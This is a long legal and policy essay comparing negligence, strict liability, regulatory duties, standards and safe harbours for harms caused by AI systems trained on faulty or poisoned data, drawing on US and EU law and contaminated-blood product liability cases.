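The House proposal would impose strict liability rather than a negligence standard. In October, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act (press release, Targeted News Service). It covers harm caused by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. A developer would be responsible even if it had taken reasonable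 care, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. By contrast, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable only if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills.

The AI LEAD Act, another Senate bill, would mix the standards by letting victims sue for negligence, strict liability or breach of warranty, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. In congress.wiki's copy of the text, the negligence provision would make developers liable for failing to use reasonable care in a product's design.

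The Trump administration would rather use existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Fathom notes that courts generally apply negligence when an intangible service causes harm, although Bessent's statement sounds like strict liability. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents show how careful AI companies have to be, or how to divide responsibility between a developer and its model's users.

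Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for three changes to make companies answer for their systems. Weil told Bloomberg that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". This can happen under a negligence rule whenever neither the developer nor the user was careless. An administration that wants creators to be liable for whatever they build would need a new statute.

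### How Colorado dropped its duty of care

In 2024, Colorado enacted an AI Act that would have required developers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment that an AI system produces. The duty never took effect. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports that the state repealed and replaced the act on 14 May 2026.

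The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and relies mainly on disclosure. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language summary, explains that developers must tell the businesses that use their systems about the systems' purpose, known limits and categories of training data. A developer could apparently disclose "web pages" as a category without revealing how well it had cleaned them.

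Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that a bank must show customers the data its AI used to refuse them a loan and give them a way to correct mistakes. This will help someone whose income is wrong in the bank's records, but not someone refused because the model was trained on faulty data.

People cannot sue under the new law. The attorney general enforces it, and until 2030 a company will have 60 days to fix a violation unless it was deliberate or repeated. In lawsuits under the state's existing discrimination laws, however, a developer and the business using its system will share liability according to how much each was at fault.

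### The losses that careful developers leave behind

In the $1 billion example, a developer that does enhanced cleaning leaves other people with an expected $8 million of harm. Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework for AI agents if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties, and the same doubt applies to training data.

One reply is that people face many risks that nobody has to pay for. Fathom gives the example of driving at night, which is dangerous but not in itself negligent. The comparison is less convincing for a company that sells answers to millions of people, because drivers mostly impose similar risks on one another, while the family imposes none on the company.

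Supporters of negligence can also say that lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people, and that health insurance or a public fund could pay for the child's treatment without a lawsuit. This is true, but taxpayers or policyholders would then pay instead of the company that profited.

The better reply is that strict liability might keep useful free models off the market. Van der Merwe and colleagues think negligence is less likely to do so. In the example, the developer would need only the $8 million for enhanced cleaning, not $16 million. This argument is much weaker for a profitable chatbot.

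### Asking a jury to judge research

To apply the Hand formula, a jury needs to know what each filter would have cost and how much harm it would have prevented. Researchers often disagree about this. The jury may also have to reconstruct what was reasonable years earlier, after an accident has made the danger look obvious. Fathom expresses sympathy for a juror who must decide whether a company chose sensible tests ten years ago, and doubt that the verdict would by then give developers much guidance. Most claims also settle before judgment, so courts produce few rulings for others to learn from.

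Juries already judge surgeons and engineers with help from expert witnesses. In AI this help may be less reliable, because many leading researchers have close professional and social ties to AI companies. Courts could appoint independent experts, and many cases will be simpler than a dispute over two advanced filters. For example, a jury doesn't need to understand machine learning to find a company negligent for buying a medical data set and never opening it.

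### When nobody knows the standard

Developers have to decide how thoroughly to clean their training data before a court tells them what was required. LawAI warned US senators in a statement that applying liability law to AI may lead to "inconsistency and uncertainty". Each of the 50 states has its own tort law, so using the same filter could be negligent in one state but not in another.

Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) that this uncertainty can push people towards too little care or too much. Suppose courts would find basic cleaning negligent 20% of the time and would always accept enhanced cleaning. Basic cleaning would then cost the developer $2 million plus 20% of the $20 million of expected harm, or $6 million. Enhanced cleaning costs $8 million, so the developer would choose basic cleaning, as it would whenever the chance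 of basic cleaning being found negligent was below 30%.

Now suppose the developer could pay $12 million for a level of cleaning that lowers the chance of harm from 0.8% to 0.6%. The extra $4 million averts only $2 million of harm, so the Hand formula doesn't require it. But if the developer thinks there is a 60% chance that a court will find enhanced cleaning negligent, and is sure the court would accept the $12 million level, enhanced cleaning has an expected cost of $12.8 million. That is more than $12 million, so the developer will choose the more expensive level even though it is wasteful. Excessive caution with training data can also cause harm. A nervous developer might delete most medical text, including the pages that give the right dose.

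In Craswell and Calfee's analysis, mild uncertainty about the legal standard tends to produce too much care, and severe uncertainty tends to produce too little. Too little care seems the more serious danger at present because there are so few precedents on AI. Strict liability avoids both problems because the developer doesn't have to guess whether a court will find its filters adequate.

Regulators could reduce the uncertainty by stating what reasonable care involves. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that agencies could set requirements a developer must meet to fulfil its duty, and could encourage industry standards that courts would consult. By default, compliance would be evidence of care but not a complete defence, so a developer that met every requirement could still be found negligent if it ignored an obvious and cheap precaution.

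## The case for a duty to take sufficient measures

In a negligence case, the court looks at a developer's filters after someone gets hurt. Supporters of a sufficient-measures standard want a regulator to set the precautions in advance, inspect them, and stop a careless developer before the public uses its model. An inspector could have asked the company in the example how it checked medical text and made it improve the filter months before the parent typed the question.

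Damages can pay for the child's treatment but can't undo the injury, which is one reason to act early. Another is that the threat of damages is sometimes too weak to make developers careful.

### When harm is hard to trace or too large to pay for

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, bases the choice between liability and regulation on whether the authorities or private parties know more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue that party, and what each system costs to run. Shavell concludes that liability suits the typical accident, while serious hazards to health or the environment need direct controls.

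Some harms from training data are fairly easy to trace. If a chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a drug, the patient's family knows which chatbot it was. But a person refused a loan may never learn that the bank's scoring model was trained on faulty data, and thousands of people might each lose too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

In the $1 billion example, let q be the share of harms for which courts hold the developer liable, out of those for which it ought to pay. Under strict liability, its expected costs in millions of dollars are:

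- basic cleaning: 2 + 20q
- enhanced cleaning: 8 + 8q

Enhanced cleaning is cheaper for the developer only if 12q is greater than 6, meaning victims trace more than half of the harms. Under negligence, a developer that does enhanced cleaning owes nothing, so its total cost is 8. It will choose enhanced cleaning if 20q is greater than 6, meaning victims trace more than 30% of the harms.

These thresholds correspond to the amount a developer must be able to lose before damages deter it, which is $500 million under strict liability and $300 million under negligence. Paying $1 billion after half of all accidents costs the same on average as paying $500 million after every one. A developer may also have both limited assets and a chance of not being sued. In Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, the expected payment after an accident is the chance of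 a lawsuit multiplied by the smaller of the harm and the company's assets. A developer with $700 million to lose and a 60% chance of being sued expects to pay $420 million, which is too little to make it careful under strict liability but enough under negligence.

Courts could make up for untraced harms by raising damages. The rule in *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) is to divide the harm by the chance of liability. If each accident does $1 billion of harm and a developer is held liable for one in four of its accidents, it would owe $4 billion each time it is held liable. This works for a company that has $4 billion but makes no difference to one with $700 million, which could not pay even the original $1 billion.

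### What an inspector can add

An inspector only has to see that a developer did basic cleaning where the rules required enhanced cleaning, and does not have to trace any harm. Basic cleaning saves the developer $6 million. If the regulator inspects one developer in five and fines every violator it inspects, the penalty must exceed $30 million for the expected fine to outweigh that saving. If inspectors recognised inadequate cleaning only half the time, the penalty would have to exceed $60 million.

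A company with $100 million to lose would take a $30 million fine seriously, even though the company in this example is far too small for damages alone to make it careful. The fine also doesn't depend on an accident, which might happen years later, after the company has closed.

The EU's AI Act may not allow a large enough fine. It limits fines to €15 million or 3% of turnover, so, ignoring exchange rates, only a company with a turnover above €1 billion could be fined more than €30 million. For a company whose maximum fine is €15 million, the regulator would have to inspect more than two in five developers. The regulator could also keep the system off the market, which might cost the developer much more than the fine.

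Regulators pay for inspections even when nothing goes wrong, whereas courts become involved only after harm. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell's 2008 article cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar a victim receives.

### One standard for different developers

Regulators usually know less about a model's risks than its developer does. In Shavell's 1983 analysis, they know the average harm that companies could cause but not how much each one could cause, so they set one level of care for everyone. The table applies the same costs and accident rates to three developers whose models could do different amounts of harm.

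| Possible harm | Total expected cost, basic | Total expected cost, enhanced | Total expected cost, exhaustive | Cheapest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $4 million | $8.8 million | $30.5 million | Basic |
| $1 billion | $22 million | $16 million | $35 million | Enhanced |
| $10 billion | $202 million | $88 million | $80 million | Exhaustive |

A rule requiring enhanced cleaning for every model would waste $4.8 million on the least dangerous one and leave the most dangerous one's data insufficiently cleaned. Liability can adjust to these differences because each developer calculates how much cleaning is worthwhile for its own model.

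Shavell recommends using both regulation and liability in most cases. The regulator sets a minimum, and the threat of damages pushes developers of riskier models beyond it. The minimum can then be lower than it would need to be without liability. But liability is enough by itself if companies can always pay and victims always sue, and it adds nothing to regulation if the threat of damages is very weak.

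A low minimum can also have a larger effect than its requirements suggest. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci show that a company that cannot pay in full may find only a major violation worthwhile, and that a regulator can rule out that violation with a standard below the ideal level. Suppose a developer has $250 million to lose under negligence. Basic cleaning costs it $7 million ($2 million plus 2% of $250 million), so it prefers that to enhanced cleaning, which costs $8 million.

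Suppose the regulator requires at least an intermediate level of cleaning, which costs $5 million and leaves a 1.4% chance of harm. A developer that chooses this level is still negligent, so its expected cost, including liability, is $8.5 million. Enhanced cleaning is then the cheapest lawful choice, even though the regulator didn't require it.

### Making developers plan

A regulator that cannot judge filters may still be able to judge how a developer chooses and tests them. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) analyses rules that require companies to plan how they will achieve a public goal but let them choose the means. It contrasts these with technology-based rules, which prescribe the means, and performance-based rules, which prescribe the result.

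For training data, a technology-based rule might require every developer to run a particular classifier on its documents. A performance-based rule might allow no more than one bad document in 100,000. A management-based rule would require the developer to identify how harmful text could get in, choose checks, test them, record the results and correct what fails. Article 10 of the AI Act, which lists data governance practices, contains a good deal of management-based regulation.

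A duty to take sufficient measures suits cases where companies differ widely and regulators have trouble measuring the result. Both conditions apply to web-scale data. Coglianese and Starobin (2020), in *Management-Based Regulation*, add that companies may find cheaper ways to achieve the intended result. For example, the developer of a medical chatbot could concentrate on pages about dosing, while the developer of a coding model could look for insecure code.

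But this freedom makes the regulator's job harder. Coglianese and Lazer observe that officials may have to intervene at several stages of production, and that it is often unclear what good management consists of. An inspector can easily see that a developer has a plan for dealing with data poisoning, but needs some expertise to see that the plan is poor.

### Whether planning rules have worked elsewhere

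The best evidence comes from American factories. In the 1980s and 1990s, several states required plants that used toxic chemicals to study their production and plan how to pollute less. Some, including Massachusetts, did not require plants to carry out their plans.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, evaluated 14 such state programmes by comparing changes in reported pollution at manufacturing plants in states with and without them. The planning rules were associated with a fall of nearly 30% in toxic releases. The effect seemed to disappear about six years after a state adopted its programme. One plausible explanation is that plants find the cheap improvements when they write their first plan and find few more when they write later ones.

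Another study, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, used differences in when states adopted their programmes and found strong evidence that such policies can affect pollution. Both studies relied on the plants' own reported figures. A version of the second study published by Brandeis University notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on how well regulators can verify them. The same difficulty arises when a developer reports its own filter's error rate.

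Food safety improved more, but the evidence about the cause is weaker. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to adopt a system called hazard analysis and critical control points. A plant lists the ways its food could become unsafe, finds the steps where it can prevent this, sets a limit for each step, such as a temperature, and records what it does when a reading exceeds the limit. Government tests found salmonella on about 20% of broiler chickens before the rule and about 10% in the first years after it.

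That is a before-and-after comparison without a control group, and planning was only part of the rule. The department also set a pass mark for salmonella, so its inspectors checked results as well as plans. The fall therefore doesn't show how much planning alone would have achieved.

Supreme Beef Processors, a Texas company that ground beef, later failed the salmonella pass mark repeatedly. The department tried to withdraw its inspectors, which would have closed the plant. In *Supreme Beef Processors v. USDA* (2001), a federal appeals court ruled for the company because the statute allowed action against insanitary conditions in a plant, but salmonella could already have been in the meat when it arrived. A developer that copies the web also receives contaminated material from strangers, so a law that sets a pass mark for training data should state explicitly that the developer is responsible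 for the data it takes in.

There is little other evidence. Coglianese and Nash (2006) found relatively few empirical studies of management-based strategies. The pollution results suggest that requiring companies to plan can change what they do, even where the law doesn't require them to follow the plan. But those results don't show that a planning requirement would improve training data, where a saboteur may be working against the plan.

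### What "sufficient" can mean

The simplest definition of sufficient measures is a fixed list of steps. A regulator could require developers to remove duplicates, run a keyword filter and have staff read 4,000 random documents. Developers would know what to do, and an inspector could check compliance in a day. But a developer could complete the list and still miss the leaflet, because none of the steps concerns doses.

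A second definition is the state of the art, which rises as methods improve. It can mean the best method demonstrated so far or the methods that competent developers generally accept. The AI Act refers to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, so a promising filter that a university published last month probably wouldn't count. The Act's wording protects developers from having to adopt every new method, but it may also excuse an industry that is slow to adopt a good one, as the tugboat owners were with radios.

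The third is proportionate cost, which requires a precaution unless it costs too much for the risk it removes. Britain has used a version of this test for workplace safety since the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which requires employers to ensure their workers' safety "so far as is reasonably practicable". A breach is a crime even if nobody gets hurt, and the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

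British courts also set a higher standard than the Hand formula. Since *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), they have excused an employer from a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. In the $1 billion example, moving from enhanced to exhaustive cleaning costs $22 million, more than seven times the $3 million of harm it averts. A developer could probably refuse that upgrade under the British test. It would have more trouble refusing one that costs $4 million and averts $2 million of harm, although it could refuse both under the Hand formula.

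The European Commission thought even this was too weak. A 1989 European directive required employers to "ensure" workers' safety and did not include the qualification "reasonably practicable", so the Commission took Britain to the European Court of Justice for implementing it badly, according to a summary from the British Health and Safety Executive. The Commission argued that the phrase gave employers an escape clause, according to Agence Europe's *Court accepts “reasonably practicable” qualification in British legislation* (2007).

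In *Commission of the European Communities v. United Kingdom* (2007), case C-127/05, the court held that the directive's duty to ensure safety did not require employers to be liable without fault. The Commission therefore lost, because it had not shown that the British wording broke the directive.

The judgment is narrower than a general approval of weighing safety against cost. McDonald notes in *Being reasonable* that the Commission failed to present a sufficiently clear and evidence-based argument. McDonald also thought the matter might not be over, because the Advocate General, who advises the court, had expressed doubts about clauses that excuse employers for reasons beyond technical impossibility. Still, a legislature that wants developers to be liable for every failure in their training data should say so, because a court may read "ensure" as a duty to take precautions.

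### How a vague duty becomes a checklist

The phrase "to the best extent possible" is too vague for an inspector to check compliance against. Developers and regulators need something more specific, which they usually get from technical standards written for industry by committees of experts.

The main international standards for data quality in analytics and machine learning are the ISO/IEC 5259 series, most of which appeared in 2024. One part defines measures of qualities such as accuracy, completeness, balance and representativeness. Others cover how to manage data quality and how to acquire, prepare and label data. A hospital applying the standards to its scans might measure the share of labels that match biopsy results, set a target, test a sample and record how it dealt with any errors.

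The series largely leaves the target to the organisation. One hospital could aim for 99.9% correct labels and another for 95%, and both could follow the same procedure. This makes sense for a standard that has to cover both cancer scans and film recommendations, but compliance shows little about the data unless the reader also knows the target.

In Europe, standards can also have a legal effect. The process has several steps:

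1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act's requirements.
2. A committee drafts them, and national standards bodies comment and vote.
3. The Commission assesses the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
4. The law then presumes that a system that follows the standard meets the requirements the standard covers.

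A developer can comply without following the standard, but the presumption then doesn't apply and the developer must show that its measures are adequate. Most will probably prefer the standard. A regulator can challenge the presumption, but in practice it would have to explain why measures the Commission accepted were not enough.

The committee's projects include a standard on the quality and governance of data sets and another on managing bias. The programme missed its original deadline of April 2025, and the Commission gave the lack of standards as a reason for postponing the duties on high-risk systems. Following either standard cannot create a presumption of conformity until the standard's reference appears in the Official Journal, and following ISO/IEC 5259 does not create one either.

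If developers train and test a system on data reflecting the setting in which it will work, the Act presumes that they have taken proper account of that setting. This presumption depends on the data itself, so developers cannot rely on it just by keeping good records.

### Safe harbours and voluntary audits

A safe harbour goes further than a presumption, because it shields anyone who followed stated measures from some or all liability. If a strict liability law gave complete protection to developers that did enhanced cleaning, the developer in the example would spend $8 million and owe nothing for the remaining harm. The rule would then work much like negligence, except that the developer would know the standard before training its model.

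Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that such protection can be worthwhile when an innovation benefits society more than it benefits the company. In some situations, compliance with a safety standard should block lawsuits entirely, and in others it should only reduce the penalty. The free model, for example, is worth $50 million to the public. Its developer faces $16 million in cleaning costs and expected damages under strict liability, $12 million if compliance halves the damages, and $8 million if compliance removes them. Removing the damages makes release most likely but leaves victims without compensation.

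American states already use safe harbours for data security. Under Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018, a company that suffers a breach has a defence to certain negligence-type claims if its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised industry framework. When the framework changes, the company normally has a year to conform to the new version. The defence gives companies a reason to adopt precautions that no inspector has ordered.

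A safe harbour is only as effective as the measures developers must take to qualify for it. Under the Illinois bill that OpenAI backed, a developer could qualify mainly by publishing reports, even if it filtered its training data carelessly.

The White House accord of September 2026 promises inspection, but no legal duty backs that promise. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president and Elon Musk for xAI. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord calls for four layers of control: safeguards during training and deployment, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

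*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord mentions possible future laws, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as only "a start". In December the companies agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists 31 December for forming the internal team and hiring the auditor, and 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

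| Arrangement | Who chooses the measures | What compliance earns | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient-measures duty | Legislature or regulator | No penalty | A fine or loss of market access |
| European standard cited in the Official Journal | Standards bodies, at the Commission's request | A presumption of compliance | The developer must show compliance another way |
| Safe harbour | Legislature, often by pointing to an industry framework | Protection from some or all damages | Ordinary liability |
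| White House accord | The companies | No legal protection | No legal penalty |

The accord's auditors will assess whether a company's controls work, but the company largely decides what those controls are. The accord covers training data only indirectly, through the commitment to monitor models' capabilities and alignment. An auditor would therefore have little to examine if a developer had no controls on false medical text.

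Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor might have helped design the controls it is judging, or might agree to leave major risks out of the audit's scope. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the criticism is right. Two companies could announce favourable audits after checks of very different quality.

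### Paperwork, old lists and industry drafting

The most common complaint about duties like this is that companies write documents without making their systems safer. A developer could write a good plan for detecting poisoned text and never run the detector. The American pollution programmes suggest that planning can have an effect, but the effect faded, which suggests that regulators should not simply ask for the same plan every year. They should require developers to test their filters and act on the results, and regulators should be able to repeat the tests. Drug regulators similarly require manufacturers to prove that a process works before relying on it.

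Lists also go out of date. A checklist from early 2025 could reasonably have measured poisoning as a percentage of the training data, but the 250-document experiment made that approach obsolete by October. Ohio's one-year rule partly addresses this problem by making companies follow revisions to the framework, but someone still has to revise it. Liability is a useful supplement, provided that compliance counts only as evidence of care.

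The hardest objection to answer is that the industry writes its own rules. Several of the companies subject to China's 96% pass mark helped draft it. Companies also supply many of the experts on standards committees, since few other organisations can pay engineers to spend years on this work. They have an interest in requiring measures that they already take and that smaller competitors would struggle to afford.

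Regulators need developers to help write the standards, because developers know how their filters work and where they fail. But a government can pay independent researchers to take part, and it can publish the reasons for each threshold and reject a weak draft. The European Commission can refuse to cite a European standard and, under certain conditions, write common specifications of its own. A legislature can also decline to make compliance a complete defence to liability, so that if the committee sets the standard too low, companies that merely follow it may still have to pay the people they injure.

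## Should developers pay for defects no one could detect? Contaminated blood and product liability

A developer can take every measure a regulator requires and still train on a harmful document that no filter or inspector would have caught. Blood services once had a similar problem. They knew that some donated blood carried hepatitis, a liver disease, but had no test to identify the infected bags. An English court made the supplier pay under product liability, the law on injuries that defective products cause, but most American legislatures decided that suppliers should pay only if they were at fault.

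### Infected blood in England

Britain began routine screening of donated blood for hepatitis C in September 1991. 114 people who had caught the virus from transfusions sued the National Blood Authority and a Welsh health trust. They relied on the Consumer Protection Act 1987 rather than claiming negligence. The Act put a 1985 European directive into British law. Under the directive, a producer who was not at fault is still liable for harm from a defective product, and a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

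In *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), the authority argued that people could expect reasonable precautions but not perfectly clean blood, and that it had no choice but to supply hospitals. Mr Justice Burton, in the Queen's Bench Division, rejected both arguments. He reasoned that patients expect blood to be safe, whatever tests the supplier has run. Doctors knew about the risk but rarely mentioned it, so patients had never agreed to "a form of Russian roulette".

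He also held that whether the authority could have avoided the infection was irrelevant to whether the blood was defective. He had heard about 20 days of evidence on which tests the authority could have introduced, and when. If that evidence counted, claimants would have to prove something very like negligence, which the directive was meant to spare them.

The authority also relied on the development risk defence, under which a producer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Nobody could have found the virus in these particular bags, so the authority said the defence applied. Burton asked instead whether anyone knew that blood could carry this infection. Doctors did know, so the authority had supplied the blood at its own risk. On this reading, the defence covers a new kind of problem only until knowledge of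 it becomes accessible, whether or not the producer has heard of it.

Courts elsewhere had disagreed about hidden dangers of a known kind. Burton discussed three of their decisions:

| Case | Hidden danger | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1995 | A crack in a mineral water bottle, which exploded | Liable: people had long known that such bottles could burst |
| Netherlands, 1999 | HIV in blood donated too soon after infection for the usual tests to detect | Not liable: the blood was defective, but the defence succeeded |
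| Australia, 2000 | Hepatitis A in oysters | Not liable: nobody could have found the virus in those oysters |
| England, 2001 | Hepatitis C in blood | Liable: the risk was known |

The results depend mainly on whether "the defect" means the general problem or its presence in one item. The Australian statute referred more clearly to the individual item, but the European courts were interpreting the same directive.

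Burton also considered what would follow if he was wrong about the law. He concluded that from March 1988 the authority could have used surrogate tests, which look for other signs that often accompany an infection, and that by March 1990 a test for the virus itself could have revealed infected donations. On these findings, some of the harm was preventable, but the ruling on strict liability also covers harm that nobody could have prevented.

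### Two cases about artificial hips

Later English judges have been less strict. The High Court's *Wilkes v DePuy International Limited* (2016) concerned an artificial hip component called the C-Stem. European rules required makers of medical devices to reduce risks as far as possible and tell users about those that remained. DAC Beachcroft's *The Consumer Protection Act revisited* explains that the judge thought the remaining risk had to be weighed against the benefits to decide whether it was acceptable.

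Mrs Justice Andrews took the same approach in the High Court case *Gee & Ors v Depuy International Ltd* (2018). The 312 claimants had received artificial hips in which metal moved against metal, and they said the resulting debris had made them need further surgery. She held that the tendency to shed debris was not itself a defect, and that the claimants had not proved these hips were materially more likely to fail within ten years than comparable ones.

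She thought courts should sometimes consider whether a product's danger was avoidable and what benefits the product offered. For example, a new cancer drug might work better than any other but have a rare and serious side effect. A judge who ignored the benefit could hardly work out how much safety patients were entitled to expect. She also thought that, in a suitable case, people might not be entitled to expect a level of safety that was scientifically impossible or prohibitively expensive.

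Andrews did not extend that last remark, on which a developer would rely, to cases like infected blood. She wrote that if a contaminant makes a product unsafe, it is "nothing to the point" how it got there. This makes a chatbot's general error rate look more like the hips and a planted leaflet more like the virus.

### The American answer

In 1960 Frances Cunningham went to an Illinois hospital with anaemia and, she alleged, caught hepatitis from a transfusion. The Supreme Court of Illinois ruled in *Cunningham v. MacNeal Memorial Hospital* (1970) that, if her allegations were true, the hospital was strictly liable. The hospital argued that it had provided a service, but the court held that the hospital had sold a product. The court refused to consider whether anyone could have detected the virus. It quoted an earlier opinion that compared blood with canned meat, which a seller cannot inspect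 without opening the can, which makes the meat unsaleable.

The case alarmed hospitals. TIME's *Medicine*, covering one round of the litigation, reported that more than 20,000 Americans had caught this kind of hepatitis in the previous five years, many of them from transfusions. In *Strict Product Liability*, Oldham (1972) thought the decision could be sound only if a hospital could escape liability by showing that the blood supplier had taken reasonable care to choose healthy donors. That rule would have been the softened outcome duty of civil law, under which the supplier must prove that it was not at fault.

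Legislatures went further, with about 25 states protecting blood suppliers from strict liability by 1970 and Illinois joining them in July 1971. According to Casebriefs' *United Blood Services, Division of Blood Systems, Inc. v. Quintana*, nearly all American jurisdictions now have such laws, known as blood shield statutes. Colorado's statute classifies a transfusion as a medical service, not a sale, and makes suppliers liable only for negligence or deliberate misconduct.

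Even with this protection, a blood bank could not rely solely on following industry practice. In May 1983, surgeons in Colorado gave Susie Quintana plasma during an emergency operation, and she later developed AIDS. No direct test for the virus existed when the donor gave the blood that April. United Blood Services, which supplied the plasma, had revised its screening after government recommendations, and a jury found that it had not been negligent.

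In *United Blood Services v. Quintana* (1992), the Supreme Court of Colorado ordered a new trial because the trial judge had excluded experts who would have testified that the whole industry's screening was inadequate. The court held that following professional custom creates only a presumption of due care, which a claimant can rebut. It quoted *The T.J. Hooper*, the tugboat case about radios.

The Quintanas had a good comparison in the centres that collected plasma from paid donors, which had already begun asking direct questions about risk and running surrogate tests. The infected donor later confirmed under oath that they would have answered yes to at least one of six direct questions. At the second trial, the jury found the 1983 industry standard itself deficient and awarded Quintana more than $6 million.

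A fault standard can therefore help victims where a safer practice already exists, even if only a minority follows it. With training data, for example, one developer might give little weight to pages anyone can edit, while its competitors treat every page alike. But if no developer has a workable defence against a particular kind of poisoning, its victims would get nothing under a shield statute, though they would win under the law the English claimants relied on.

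### Whether the rules affected safety or supply

Colorado's legislature justified its statute by predicting that strict liability "may inhibit the exercise of sound medical judgment" and make materials for transfusions less available. Illinois's strict rule was in force too briefly to provide much evidence for or against that prediction.

The size of the effect would depend on how often blood was infected. Mondaq's *Hepatitis C Judgment* (2001) estimates total compensation of more than £6 million for the 114 English claimants, or about £53,000 each. If each infected bag led to one award of that size, compensation would cost £530 per bag supplied when one in 100 was infected, but £53 when one in 1,000 was. A blood service could probably absorb £53 far more easily, so the threat to supply falls as screening improves.

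We can learn little from the English claims about how strict liability affects supply, since the authority had to provide blood whatever it cost. The claims are also weak evidence that strict liability makes products safer. The 1987 Act was in force during the years in dispute, yet the authority started screening for hepatitis C more than a year after Germany. The authority may not have expected the Act to apply so strictly, because Burton did not rule until 2001.

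America's fault rule didn't bring quick action in 1983 either. A foundation for people with haemophilia, who depended on plasma products, called for tighter screening, and plasma centres then introduced it. Pressure from patients may have mattered more than any liability rule. These episodes are too few and too different to show which rule made blood safer.

A new test can miss many infections. According to evidence in the English case, the first hepatitis C test caught about 90% of donations with the most common type of the virus but only about 30% of those with other types. If the most common type made up 40% of infections, the test would have caught 54% overall. In that case, a supplier could have met a duty to use the best available test and still left nearly half the infected bags in the supply.

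### Three kinds of defect

American law distinguishes three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from what the maker intended, such as a missing bolt in one car. The maker is liable however careful it was.
- A design defect is a danger in the product as the maker intended it, so every unit has it. Many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost, which is close to the Hand formula.
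- A warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions or tell users about a danger that the maker knew or should have known about.

The distinction between manufacturing and design defects matters most when a developer has been careful. If a court treats bad data as a manufacturing defect, the developer pays for harm caused by bad data that careful cleaning missed. The developer owes nothing if the court treats it as a design defect and finds that no better method was worth its cost.

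Lawyers for the child who received the tenfold dose would call the false leaflet a manufacturing defect. The company meant to train on accurate medical text and built filters to do so, but some of the text was false, much as the blood service meant to supply clean blood but supplied some that was contaminated.

*Cunningham* supports them on another point. American law makes an exception for some products that nobody can make completely safe, such as the rabies vaccine, which can cause serious harm but prevents a fatal disease. The Illinois court limited the exception to products that carry a risk even when pure, and refused to apply it to contaminated blood. By that reasoning, a planted leaflet is an impurity, while a model's general tendency to invent facts is more like a side effect of the vaccine.

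The company would reply that production went as planned. It chose to copy the web, knowing that some pages were false, and the software learned from those pages as designed. Burton compared the harmful item with others in the same series. An infected bag of blood differed from the clean ones, but every copy of the finished model has the same parameters, so by that test the model would be a standard product.

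But identical copies don't prove that the design is to blame. If salmonella gets into a vat of ice cream, every tub filled from it is contaminated, but few people would blame the recipe. It is better to compare the product with the developer's own specification, though this gives developers an incentive to promise less. A developer that promised to exclude false medical text would have departed from its specification, but one whose specification allowed ten bad documents per million could say that the leaflet was within the design, which would weaken the claim against it.

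The design argument is stronger when the family objects to scraping the web at all. They could propose training on licensed medical references, or having the chatbot look up doses in an official table. The court would then ask what those alternatives would cost and how much less useful they would make the chatbot. This is nearly the same inquiry as in a negligence case, and it would need many of the same experts.

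Limiting strict liability to impurities would also bring back the problem of tracing, because the company could say that its model had invented the dose. Since a parent can't tell an invented dose from a copied one, the law should apply the same standard to both, based on how safe people can expect a chatbot's medical answers to be.

Warnings could lower that expectation. Burton agreed that a product might not be defective if the public fully knew about a risk and accepted it. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes might therefore help the company, especially if it told parents to check the bottle. It would help much less with a hidden backdoor, because people who read it would not learn that a stranger may have planted instructions in the model.

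### The new European directive

Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 law for products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the EU has corrected it. Older products stay under the 1985 law, although a substantial modification can bring them under the new directive, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A chatbot launched in November 2026 might therefore fall under the new directive after a major retraining in 2027.

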